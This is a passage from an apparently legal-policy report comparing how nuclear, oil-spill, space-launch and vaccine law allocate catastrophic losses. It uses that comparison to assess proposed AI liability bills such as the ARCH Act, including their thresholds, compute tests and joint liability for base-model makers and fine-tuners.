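Suppose a faulty valve caused the Ohio leak. Victims could sue the valve maker, but it would not pay the damages, because the standard insurance policy covers the reactor's owner and "any other person or organization" legally responsible for the damage, except the federal government. Lawyers call this economic channelling because it shifts the cost to the operator's cover without restricting who can be held liable. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, argues that this arrangement makes claims quicker and simpler to settle.

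Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channelling, under which victims can sue only the operator. Both the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which has members on several continents, set this rule. The operator is strictly liable for accidents of any size, so victims need no special declaration. The operator can recover the money only from a person who meant to cause the damage, or from the valve maker if their contract expressly says so.

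Both conventions require financial cover and allow countries to cap liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the current Paris arrangements, in which the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, public funds at least another €500 million, and the member states together €300 million. This €1.5 billion is much less than the American total. Canada, which belongs to neither convention, caps a power reactor operator's liability at C$1 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026).

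Under either method, victims' compensation usually comes from the same defendant, but economic channelling leaves suppliers and investors exposed to lawsuits. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times report reposted by nuclear-news, describes Japanese lenders who feared they might be liable for an accident at reactors they were to finance in Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had told them they would not be, but had not put this in writing as of July 2026.

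Both methods also give suppliers less reason to be careful. A reactor owner can make up for this by choosing its valve maker, inspecting the valves and refusing to buy from that maker again.

### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan's 1961 statute makes the nuclear operator strictly liable, with no cap, and bars suits against anyone else. In March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had compulsory cover of ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) for the plant. The statute excuses operators after exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not accept that this exception applied.

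Damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. That is about 60 times the compulsory cover, and TEPCO could not pay it. The government created a public fund within months to finance the claims, and in 2012 it bought a majority of TEPCO's voting shares for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies are repaying the fund over decades, partly through electricity bills. Japan ended up with an industry-wide pool much like the American one, but designed it only after the accident.

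The absence of a liability cap still mattered to the Fukushima victims. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an American accident involving three reactors at one site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Under that limit, compensation for over $42 billion of the Fukushima losses would have depended on Congress.

Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, well above its defences, but managers put off building a higher sea wall. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that blames Japanese nuclear governance for encouraging people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge. The disaster supports the earlier worry that managers discount rare disasters, though a single case cannot show how operators would have behaved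 under a liability cap.

Legal channelling also protected the companies that supplied the reactors. Thousands of people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, and a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because only the operator could be liable.

### The dispute over the American cap

In *Duke Power*, an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two planned plants argued that the $560 million cap on liability was unconstitutional. A federal judge agreed, finding that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses and tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety.

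The Supreme Court reversed his decision. It held that a guaranteed fund, the waiver of defences and Congress's commitment to act were "a reasonably just substitute" for the right to sue a utility that might soon run out of money. It also rejected the argument about safety, because the cap did not weaken the government's review of each plant before licensing it and because the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss from an accident. The Three Mile Island accident nine months later supported the second reason, since cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, far more than the insurers paid to the public.

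Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against losses above it. The subsidy is worth roughly the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss above the cap. A $100 billion accident would exceed the cap by $83.7 billion. The cap is then worth about $840,000 a year per reactor to the owner if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, and about $8.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000.

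Published estimates of the subsidy differ widely. A 1990 study by Dubin and Rothwell, cited in *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020), extrapolated from insurance premiums to estimate the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor each year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The estimates cannot be checked against experience, because no American accident has used up even the first layer of insurance.

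### Would a nuclear-style regime work for AI?

The most detailed proposal is in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It would create a severity tier for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Frontier developers alone would be liable for these events, without proof of fault but up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. The proposal combines the legal channelling of the Paris Convention with a trigger like the extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Insurance would supplement regulation, with insurers expected to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter rules.

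Nuclear insurers give this hope some support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that they work hard to price each site's risk and have made money doing so. But it also notes that they have a state-approved monopoly and that policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. Their record is therefore evidence about the first $500 million of losses from an accident, but the AI proposal is most needed for losses well above that.

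Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, because in both cases the harm could exceed what the whole industry can pay. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if security was inadequate. Price-Anderson cover also extends to accidents caused by theft or sabotage. This part of the precedent would help the widow. However, a developer sells access to its model to millions of strangers, whereas a reactor owner does not sell access to its fuel. A rule that covered every crime those strangers committed with the model would reach far beyond sabotage.

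The same paper suggests that a liability cap could reward AI companies for voluntarily adopting strict safety practices certified by a federal body. The Price-Anderson Act is weak support for this idea because its cap was never a reward for voluntary action. Reactor operators must have a licence and the required insurance.

Some critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Kierans and colleagues cite Kapoor, who argues that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, none of which apply to AI. They reply that they are comparing AI to power stations, not weapons. This answers only part of the objection, because power stations are also few, fixed in place and dependent on scarce fuel. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge Baum's point that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those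 of a nuclear one, but they think better catalogues of AI risks are reducing this difference.

Legislatures can act without an agreed model of AI accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act when the nuclear industry had almost no track record and its experts could only guess at the worst case. A legislature could likewise start with whatever coverage AI insurers will sell and raise the amount as those insurers learn more.

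There are few frontier AI developers, so they are easy to identify, but there are also fewer companies to share a loss. If five developers had to fund a $15 billion layer equally, each would owe $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor in the nuclear scheme. The richest could afford that, but a newcomer might not be able to. Equal shares are also harder to justify among rival developers, whose models and safeguards differ, than among owners of broadly similar reactors. Sharing losses does give companies a reason to watch one another. Nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect their plants after Three Mile Island, although they were probably motivated more by fear of tighter regulation and a shared bad reputation than by the retrospective premiums.

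A more serious difficulty is that anyone can copy, alter and run an AI model released for download, whereas a reactor stays where it was built. If a stranger removes the model's safeguards and the altered version disables a power grid, it is unclear who corresponds to the nuclear operator. Channelling liability to the original developer gives victims someone who can pay, but it frees the stranger from liability, even though the stranger had the last chance to prevent the harm. A reactor owner can inspect its valve maker's work or refuse to deal with it, but the developer can do neither with a stranger who alters its model.

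It would also be hard to define what triggers the special rules. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much liability should follow from incidents of different severity. The Commission can at least measure radiation outside a plant. If a grid fails after a skilled hacker used an AI model for part of an attack, no instrument can show whether the model was responsible. An agency would have to decide the most disputed question in the case before the special rules applied. Three Mile Island suggests that the agency might decline to apply them even when the losses are large and the source is obvious.

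The liability cap is the hardest part to justify for AI. The Supreme Court thought the cap would not encourage carelessness because reactors need a federal license and a meltdown would destroy the operator's own reactor. Neither reason applies to AI. A frontier model does not need a federal license before its release, and a model that helps an attacker is undamaged, so its developer can keep selling it. A legislature could still require insurance and a shared industry fund without a cap, as Japan has done since Fukushima, but it would have to decide in advance who pays when the fund runs out.

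## How do oil, space and vaccine law divide severe losses?

Congress has divided very large losses from oil spills, rocket launches and vaccines differently from nuclear losses. An oil company is strictly liable up to a cap, but the cap does not apply if its misconduct was serious enough. A launch company insures against the accidents that a regulator considers plausible, and the government may pay for worse ones. A small tax on each vaccine dose funds compensation for injuries, and in return manufacturers avoid most lawsuits. All of these laws are in force as of December 2026, and none covers AI developers.

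### The oil spill cap

The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, makes a "responsible party" strictly liable for cleaning up a spill and for the damage it causes. The responsible party for an offshore well is the company that leases the site. Anyone can claim profits lost because of harm to property or natural resources, even if someone else owns them. A restaurant that loses customers because a nearby beach is oily can therefore recover its lost profits, unlike the businesses near the California gas leak. The Act does not cover deaths or injuries, which remain under other law.

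The U.S. Code requires a company to pay all removal costs for a spill from its offshore well, but caps its liability for damages at $75 million. Regulators have since raised that cap for inflation, first to about $134 million in 2014. A federal trust fund, financed by a tax on oil, can pay some of the claims above the cap.

Under the Act, a company loses its liability cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. Misconduct by an employee or contractor is enough, and even an inadvertent violation of a regulation can remove the cap. An AI statute could copy the exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct immediately, but the exception for regulatory violations would have little effect until there were federal safety rules for AI developers.

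Under a cap of this kind, the company pays for damage up to the cap however careful it was, and for damage above the cap only if it did something that breaks it. Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove a 2% chance of a spill that does $1 billion of damage, leaving the clean-up aside. The precaution would prevent an expected $20 million of damage. If skipping it would break the cap, taking it would also save the company $20 million in expected liability. But if skipping it would be only ordinary negligence and would violate no regulation, taking it would save the company just 2% of the $75 million cap, or $1.5 million, so the company would have little reason to spend the $10 million.

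### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The cap on damages was still $75 million, but BP, under heavy political pressure, promised to pay all legitimate claims. It set up a $20 billion fund within weeks and formally waived the cap that October. The disaster therefore does not show whether a court would have removed the cap, or how long victims would have waited for a ruling.

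The courts still had to decide how badly BP had behaved, because the answer affected the penalties. Judge Carl Barbier held a trial without a jury and ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). Fortune's *BP found to be grossly negligent in 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil* (2014) reported that he called BP's conduct reckless and its contractor Transocean's negligent. AFP (2014) reported that he assigned 67% of the responsibility to BP, 30% to Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3% to Halliburton, which supplied the cement for the well. His definition of gross negligence closely matched California's. He found that BP had known the well was especially likely to blow out. Less than an hour before the explosion, a BP supervisor on the rig had discussed abnormal results from a pressure test with an engineer on shore, and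 neither stopped the work.

The finding of gross negligence raised BP's maximum civil penalty under the Clean Water Act from $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. The Act allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In January 2015, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana used a figure of 3.19 million barrels when calculating the maximum penalty. These penalties go to the government and do not compensate victims.

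BP settled later that year with the federal government, five Gulf states and hundreds of local governments for up to $20.8 billion, payable over more than 15 years. The settlement had four main parts:

| Part of the settlement | Amount | Type of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion | Civil penalty |
| Harm to natural resources | Up to $8.8 billion | Damages |
| Economic losses of states and local governments | Up to $5.9 billion | Damages |
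| Other federal claims | $0.6 billion | Mainly reimbursement and unpaid royalties |

The two damages payments came to nearly 200 times the $75 million cap, not counting the billions of dollars that businesses and residents received through separate settlements. BP was rich enough to survive this, but the same accident might have bankrupted a small drilling company, with or without a cap.

Who would pay also depended on BP's contracts, in which it had promised to cover compensatory claims against its contractors. The court held BP to that promise, according to a statement by Halliburton in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge finds BP E&P negligent in Macondo crude oil spill*. Contracts between AI developers and the companies that use their models could also shift the cost of a disaster away from the company a jury thought most at fault.

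The case also shows that a legislature has to specify whose misconduct counts. JD Supra's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* explains that the court attributed employees' gross negligence to BP when it considered civil penalties, but could not do the same for punitive damages. Barbier thought BP's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages, but the federal appeals court for his region does not allow them against a company for an employee's recklessness unless senior management was involved or approved it. He said he would have awarded them under the law of two other regions. If an AI developer's night-shift reviewer ignored an obvious threat, whether the developer owed punitive damages could likewise depend on which court heard the case.

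Congress did not raise the cap after the spill. Opponents blocked a Senate bill that would have increased it to $10 billion, arguing that only the largest oil companies could then afford to drill offshore.

### Strict on the ground, fault in orbit

In space law, the standard of liability depends on where the damage occurs. The 1972 *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, as reproduced by McGill University, makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If the object damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

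The usual reason for the difference is that countries that operate satellites expose one another to similar dangers, whereas a farmer under a falling satellite puts nobody else at risk. Courts treat blasting more strictly than driving for the same reason.

The launching state can be the country that launches the object, the one that pays for the launch, or the one whose territory or facility is used. If there are several launching states, the victim's government can claim the whole loss from any of them. The treaty does not cap liability. It does not cover harm to a launching state's own nationals, and other victims normally need a government to bring the claim for them.

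Canada made the best-known claim under the treaty. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) reproduces the Canadian statement of claim, which describes debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were lethally so. The search and clean-up lasted until October.

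Canada spent almost C$14 million but claimed only C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, Canada left out costs it would have had anyway, such as its personnel's regular pay, and did not ask for interest. In April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly accepting liability. That was about half of the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent.

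Strict liability did not produce full payment, even though the Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own. One difficulty was that the treaty defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, while Canada was claiming the cost of finding and removing debris. Canada argued that radioactive land was damaged property, but the settlement did not resolve the point. A claims commission could have ruled on it, but the decision would have been binding only if both countries had agreed to that. Governments also settle for diplomatic reasons, so the 50% discount does not measure the strength of the claim. The case suggests that a strict liability rule for AI needs a clear list of recoverable losses, including the cost of emergency measures that prevent injuries.

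### Three layers for commercial launches

When a private company launches a rocket from Florida, the United States is a launching state and owes foreign victims on the ground full compensation. Congress has divided the cost of claims against the company into three layers. Suppose a rocket veers off course and does $4 billion of damage to a refinery and nearby houses.

Insurance pays first. The U.S. Code requires a licensed operator to show that it can cover the "maximum probable loss" to outsiders, up to $500 million, or a lower cap if the world's insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. The Code of Federal Regulations defines this loss as the largest reasonably expected from the launch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates it for each launch it licenses, leaving out losses to outsiders that have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring. If the FAA sets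 the amount at $100 million for this rocket, insurance leaves $3.9 billion unpaid. The policy must also protect the operator's contractors and customers, much as a nuclear policy protects a reactor's suppliers.

The government may pay next. The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* provides for up to $1.5 billion above the insurance, in 1989 dollars. *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put this at about $2.7 billion in 2012 prices. After a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan, which the Senate must consider within 60 days. As Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) points out, Congress could still decline to provide the money, so the usual name, indemnification, suggests a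 firmer commitment than the law makes.

The operator owes whatever remains, which is $1.2 billion in this example if Congress votes for the full $2.7 billion. Legally, the scheme limits only what the government pays. Satellite Today's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004) nevertheless described it as essentially a cap on what outsiders can recover, which it becomes in practice if the operator has no money left.

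A launch company that commits wilful misconduct loses the government's support, so its victims may collect less, whereas an oil company that does so loses a cap on its liability and its victims can collect more. In the refinery example, the victims would have to recover up to $3.9 billion from the operator alone. If legislators used public money to back up AI developers, they could avoid this problem by having the government pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from the developer.

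Companies taking part in a launch must also agree to bear their own losses. A customer whose satellite burns up cannot sue the rocket company, nor can an engine supplier whose test equipment is destroyed on the pad. These waivers reserve the launch insurance for outsiders, and they work because each company can negotiate a price and buy its own cover.

Congress made the government layer temporary in 1988 and has renewed it ever since. Supporters of the 2004 renewal argued that American companies could not compete with foreign launchers unless the government shared the risk. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that a defence bill would extend the layer again, and under the current U.S. Code it covers licence applications received by 30 September 2028. No losses from an accident are known to have reached the government layer, so Congress's willingness to pay is untested.

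This approach would be hard to apply to AI because it depends on the regulator's estimate of the maximum probable loss. The FAA knows a rocket's route, how much fuel it carries and how many people live below, but no agency could say which losses from a new AI model have more than a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring.

### A levy on vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents brought many lawsuits over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three American manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Fearing shortages, Congress passed a statute in 1986 that sends most claims to a compensation programme.

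*The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains how people injured by vaccines seek compensation. They file a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer, and one of up to eight judges called special masters decides it. They do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. Compensation comes from a trust fund financed by a tax of $0.75 on each dose.

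Petitioners can prove causation in two ways. A government table lists injuries known to be associated with each of 16 vaccines, and how soon after vaccination they appear. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. If it doesn't match, the petitioner must present a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

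A similar presumption could help victims of AI disasters, who may find causation the hardest thing to prove. But the vaccine table draws on medical research and years of injury reports. An AI table would have to presume, for example, that a model caused a certain kind of cyberattack if the attack came within a month of the model's release, and there is little evidence to support such a rule.

The programme pays for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. It pays the family $250,000 for a death and never awards punitive damages. It also pays lawyers in many unsuccessful cases if the claim had a reasonable basis, which makes small claims easier to bring.

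A petitioner who accepts an award gives up the right to sue. A petitioner who rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer, but not for unavoidable side effects. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that this limit bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

People had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs the programme. The programme had cost about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. Petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 led to about two awards per million doses distributed. Roughly 60% of all awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme therefore compensates some people who would have lost in court and probably some whom vaccines did not harm.

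Decisions on vaccine injury petitions take two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025. Annual filings had risen by 62% in a decade, while the limit of eight special masters stayed the same.

The tax does little to encourage safety because it is the same for every covered vaccine, whatever its safety record. Michigan's old flat fee for fuel tanks had the same weakness. Vaccine safety therefore depends mostly on regulators, who must approve each product before its sale. A flat levy on AI subscriptions could finance compensation in the same way, but a careless developer would pay no more per customer than a careful one. A steady levy can cover vaccine injuries because they occur frequently and separately, but a levy that raised $300 million a year would need more than 30 years to pay for one $10 billion disaster.

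### Immunity in an emergency

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, gives much stronger protection. When the health secretary issues a declaration, manufacturers, distributors, and the people who prescribe or administer products used against the emergency become immune from suit. The immunity covers any type of loss, including death, illness and fear of future illness. Products covered by the COVID-19 declaration included vaccines, drugs and tests. Courts have called the immunity "sweeping", according to the Congressional Research Service.

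The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so a patient who suffers a minor injury cannot sue even if the misconduct was deliberate. According to Bexis, who writes a blog for lawyers defending drug companies, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. The Act describes this standard as harder to meet than recklessness. BP's conduct at the Macondo well might not have met it, because nobody at BP was trying to achieve a wrongful purpose.

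Victims must also prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, according to Trial Magazine, a publication for claimants' lawyers. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer's regulated conduct cannot count as wilful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action over it, so a victim with proof of deliberate wrongdoing can still lose if officials chose not to act.

People with serious injuries can apply to a separate federal fund. GAO reports that they must do so within a year of receiving the product and show that it directly caused the injury. The fund does not pay for pain and suffering or for lawyers. The two programmes have very different records, as HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) makes clear:

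| | 1986 vaccine programme (to 1 August 2026) | PREP Act fund (to 1 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible for compensation | 13,310 | 149 |
| Payments made | 13,283 | 90 |

Of the claims they have decided, the vaccine programme found half eligible and the PREP Act fund fewer than 2%. Procedural failures explain part of the gap. Of the 7,855 claims that the fund denied, 2,673 were filed too late and 3,081 lacked the required medical records. Even excluding claims that failed for procedural reasons or concerned products outside the scheme, only about 8% succeeded. COVID-19 accounts for 14,152 of the claims filed with the fund and 60 of its payments. The comparison shows that a promise of compensation can be worth little when claimants have one year to file, must pay for any lawyer themselves and face a high standard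 of proof. It doesn't prove that the fund wrongly refused people, since many may have had illnesses unrelated to the product.

### What decides the tier, and who gets protection

Legislatures have used place, severity and state of mind to set liability tiers, and some of these are much easier to establish than others. Place can be easy, as when nobody disputed that Cosmos 954 had landed in Canada. A severity threshold requires victims to document their losses, which may take months. In the Deepwater Horizon case, the court found gross negligence more than four years after the explosion, and BP could fund compensation in the meantime only because it was rich and had waived its liability cap. A victim of an AI disaster should not have to wait for a ruling on the developer's state of mind before receiving any money. The law could avoid this by making a basic amount payable without fault, so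 that disputes about misconduct affect only the rest.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the line between the ground and orbit, but the closest is probably the line between strangers and participants. A strict rule could protect people like the widow's husband, who never used the model, while businesses that build products on the model could divide their own losses by contract, as launch companies do.

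Congress gave the most protection where it wanted an activity to continue and feared that liability would stop it. Nuclear companies had threatened to withdraw, vaccine makers were already leaving, and launch companies faced foreign competition. For emergency medicines, Congress wanted companies to act before anyone could be sure of the risks. Oil fits this pattern less well, because the 1990 Act was mainly a response to a disaster and increased liability. However, worries about driving out smaller drillers later helped preserve the liability cap.

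AI developers seeking similar treatment could point to competition with China, much as launch companies pointed to foreign rivals. But vaccines, reactors and rockets all need federal approval or a licence, so a regulator could still stop an unsafe product when Congress reduced the pressure from lawsuits. The oil cap in the table is the 1990 figure for an offshore well.

| Regime | Trigger | Standard | Who pays | Cap | What breaks the cap or protection |
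|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act | Oil spill | Strict liability | Company leasing the site; a trust fund for some of the excess | All clean-up costs plus $75 million | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach of a federal safety rule |
| Space Liability Convention | Damage by a space object | Strict on the ground and for aircraft; fault in space | Launching state | None | No cap to break |
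| US commercial launch law | Outsiders' claims from a licensed launch | Ordinary tort law | Insurer, then the government if Congress agrees, then the operator | None on the operator; $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars on the government | Operator's wilful misconduct ends government cover |
| 1986 vaccine programme | Injury from a listed vaccine | No fault; causation presumed for listed injuries | Fund financed by a tax on doses | $250,000 for a death; no punitive damages | Victim can reject the result and bring a limited suit |
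| PREP Act | Loss from a product covered by an emergency declaration | Immunity from suit | Federal fund, for serious injury or death only | Companies owe nothing | Wilful misconduct causing death or serious physical injury |

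## Which AI bills would impose strict liability, and for which harms?

As of December 2026, no American legislature has made AI developers strictly liable for severe harm, and the proposals to do so differ in which harms they cover. The ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures, covers only catastrophes and makes only frontier developers pay. A Rhode Island bill that failed in 2026 would have covered injuries of any size, but only if the AI system did something that would be wrongful if a human did it. The federal proposals and a New Jersey bill mostly build on product liability and have no severity threshold.

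### Four triggers for a strict tier

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a template with a blank for the state's name. The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to apply the Restatement tests. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", and it could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Any of four outcomes would count as catastrophic:

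- at least 100 people die;
- at least 500 people suffer substantial physical injury or illness;
- critical infrastructure suffers significant disruption;
- property damage exceeds $1 billion within twelve months.

The infrastructure trigger is the only one without a numerical threshold. It uses a federal definition of critical infrastructure and adds anything whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. A cyberattack that stopped payments for a week would surely qualify, but one that stopped them for two hours might not, and the developer wouldn't know until a court interpreted the word "significant".

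Anthropic's draft federal bill sets a lower threshold for deaths and injuries. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a federal judge could block a model at the government's request if the model might foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in the near future. Baker Botts adds that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

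The ARCH Act's four triggers determine when strict liability applies, but the Act does not list the losses victims can then recover. A blackout that closed a thousand restaurants without damaging them would satisfy the infrastructure trigger, but a judge could still apply the usual rule against claims for purely economic loss. The Oil Pollution Act avoids this problem by expressly allowing claims for lost profits.

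### Ninety-nine deaths or a hundred

Suppose the attack that killed the widow's husband had killed 99 people, injured fewer than 500 and done less than $1 billion in property damage. The ARCH Act would not apply, and her chance of winning would be 10.5%, the same as in a negligence claim today. If one more person died, she would no longer have to prove breach, and the statute would probably settle duty too. She would still have a 50% chance on each of the two causation questions, so her overall chance would rise to 25%. With each life valued at $10 million, the hundredth death would raise the developer's expected liability from about $104 million to $250 million.

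This jump does little to weaken deterrence, because a developer deciding whether to pay for a precaution cannot know whether an attack would kill 60 people or 600. It is harder to justify to the families, because two widows with the same loss would have very different claims depending on how many other people the attack killed. But the bill leaves negligence and product liability claims in place, so the 99 families would be no worse off than they are now. In most federal appeals courts, victims of smaller nuclear accidents cannot count on keeping such claims.

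The threshold is also easier to reach than it looks, because the bill adds up deaths and injuries over any twelve months and across all of a developer's models. If the attack killed 99 people and a chatbot from the same company caused a suicide eight months later, the total would reach 100, and all the families could apparently rely on strict liability. Nine unconnected deaths a month would pass the threshold within a year. The bill does not exclude users, so parents like those in *Raine* might benefit.

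Aggregation makes sense if the aim is to make developers pay for all the deaths they cause. It fits less well with the premise that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, because the total depends on both how dangerous a model is and how many people use it. A company with a billion users could reach 100 deaths long before a smaller rival with a riskier model. Aggregation would also complicate lawsuits. The widow might have to prove that a chatbot caused a stranger's suicide, and the developer would have a strong reason to contest that one death.

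### Which developers would be liable?

A company is a frontier developer under the ARCH Act if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (100 trillion trillion) and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one that can handle at least two kinds of mental task, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe on the scale of the four triggers.

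The 10²⁶ figure therefore applies to the developer's training runs, not to the model that caused the harm. A single run above that figure is enough to make a company strictly liable for every frontier model it controls, however little computing power that model took. The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), instead describes the figure as a test of the model, which would make the bill much narrower. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so a test of each model would not cover them.

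H5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), applied its threshold to each model separately. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, along with their derivatives. It would not have covered most of the models Kaplan described. A company also cannot avoid the ARCH Act by keeping each new model just below the threshold, whereas nuclear law lets a plant with several small reactors stay out of the shared insurance layer.

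The ARCH Act doesn't cover a company that has never crossed its computing threshold, whatever the company's models can do. This gap will grow if training becomes more efficient. For example, if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of five each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years. The institute put the threshold in square brackets, so a state can choose a lower one, but the state would have to keep revising it.

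A bill could also use revenue or spending to decide which developers it covers. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Such a test selects companies that can pay damages, which matters more for liability than for safety rules, but it would miss a company with little money and a dangerous model.

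The capability test is easier to apply in court than before a model's release. After a disaster, victims can point to the harm as proof that the model could cause it. Before release, the developer may not know whether its model has that capability, so the bill also needs a threshold that the developer can check in advance.

### A base model and its fine-tuned copy

The ARCH Act makes all frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. Suppose one company trains a base model and another fine-tunes it, training it further on additional data to make it better at biology. Both companies have carried out training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The fine-tuning makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a criminal uses the new version to cause $2 billion of harm. If both companies are liable under the Act, victims could recover their full damages from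 either one.

Victims could collect the full $2 billion from either company. If they collected it from the maker of the base model, that company could claim a contribution from the fine-tuner based on how much each company's work had caused the harm. If the base model accounted for 25% of the harm and the fine-tuning for 75%, the maker of the base model could claim $1.5 billion. But if the fine-tuner had only $500 million, the maker of the base model would bear $1.5 billion of the loss, three times its share. It could avoid liability only by showing that its contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a proximate cause.

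A start-up that fine-tunes a model but has never carried out a training run above the threshold is not a frontier developer. In that case, only the maker of the base model is strictly liable, even if the start-up's changes made the model dangerous. Victims could still sue the start-up for negligence. The bill gives the larger company a reason to be careful about whom it lets modify its model, but does not add to the start-up's own incentive to take care.

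The bill exempts deployers for similar reasons. It also exempts businesses that build the model into their products, resellers, cloud providers, ordinary users, suppliers of tools and data, and universities, unless they are affiliates of a frontier developer. These exemptions resemble legal channelling in nuclear law, but they apply only to the new strict liability claim, so a victim could still sue a careless hospital or power company under ordinary law.

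The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a companion model bill on product defects, has no such exemption for deployers. Under it, courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, then divide the cost according to each party's contribution. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. In a state that passed both bills, the families of the 99 victims could sue under this one.

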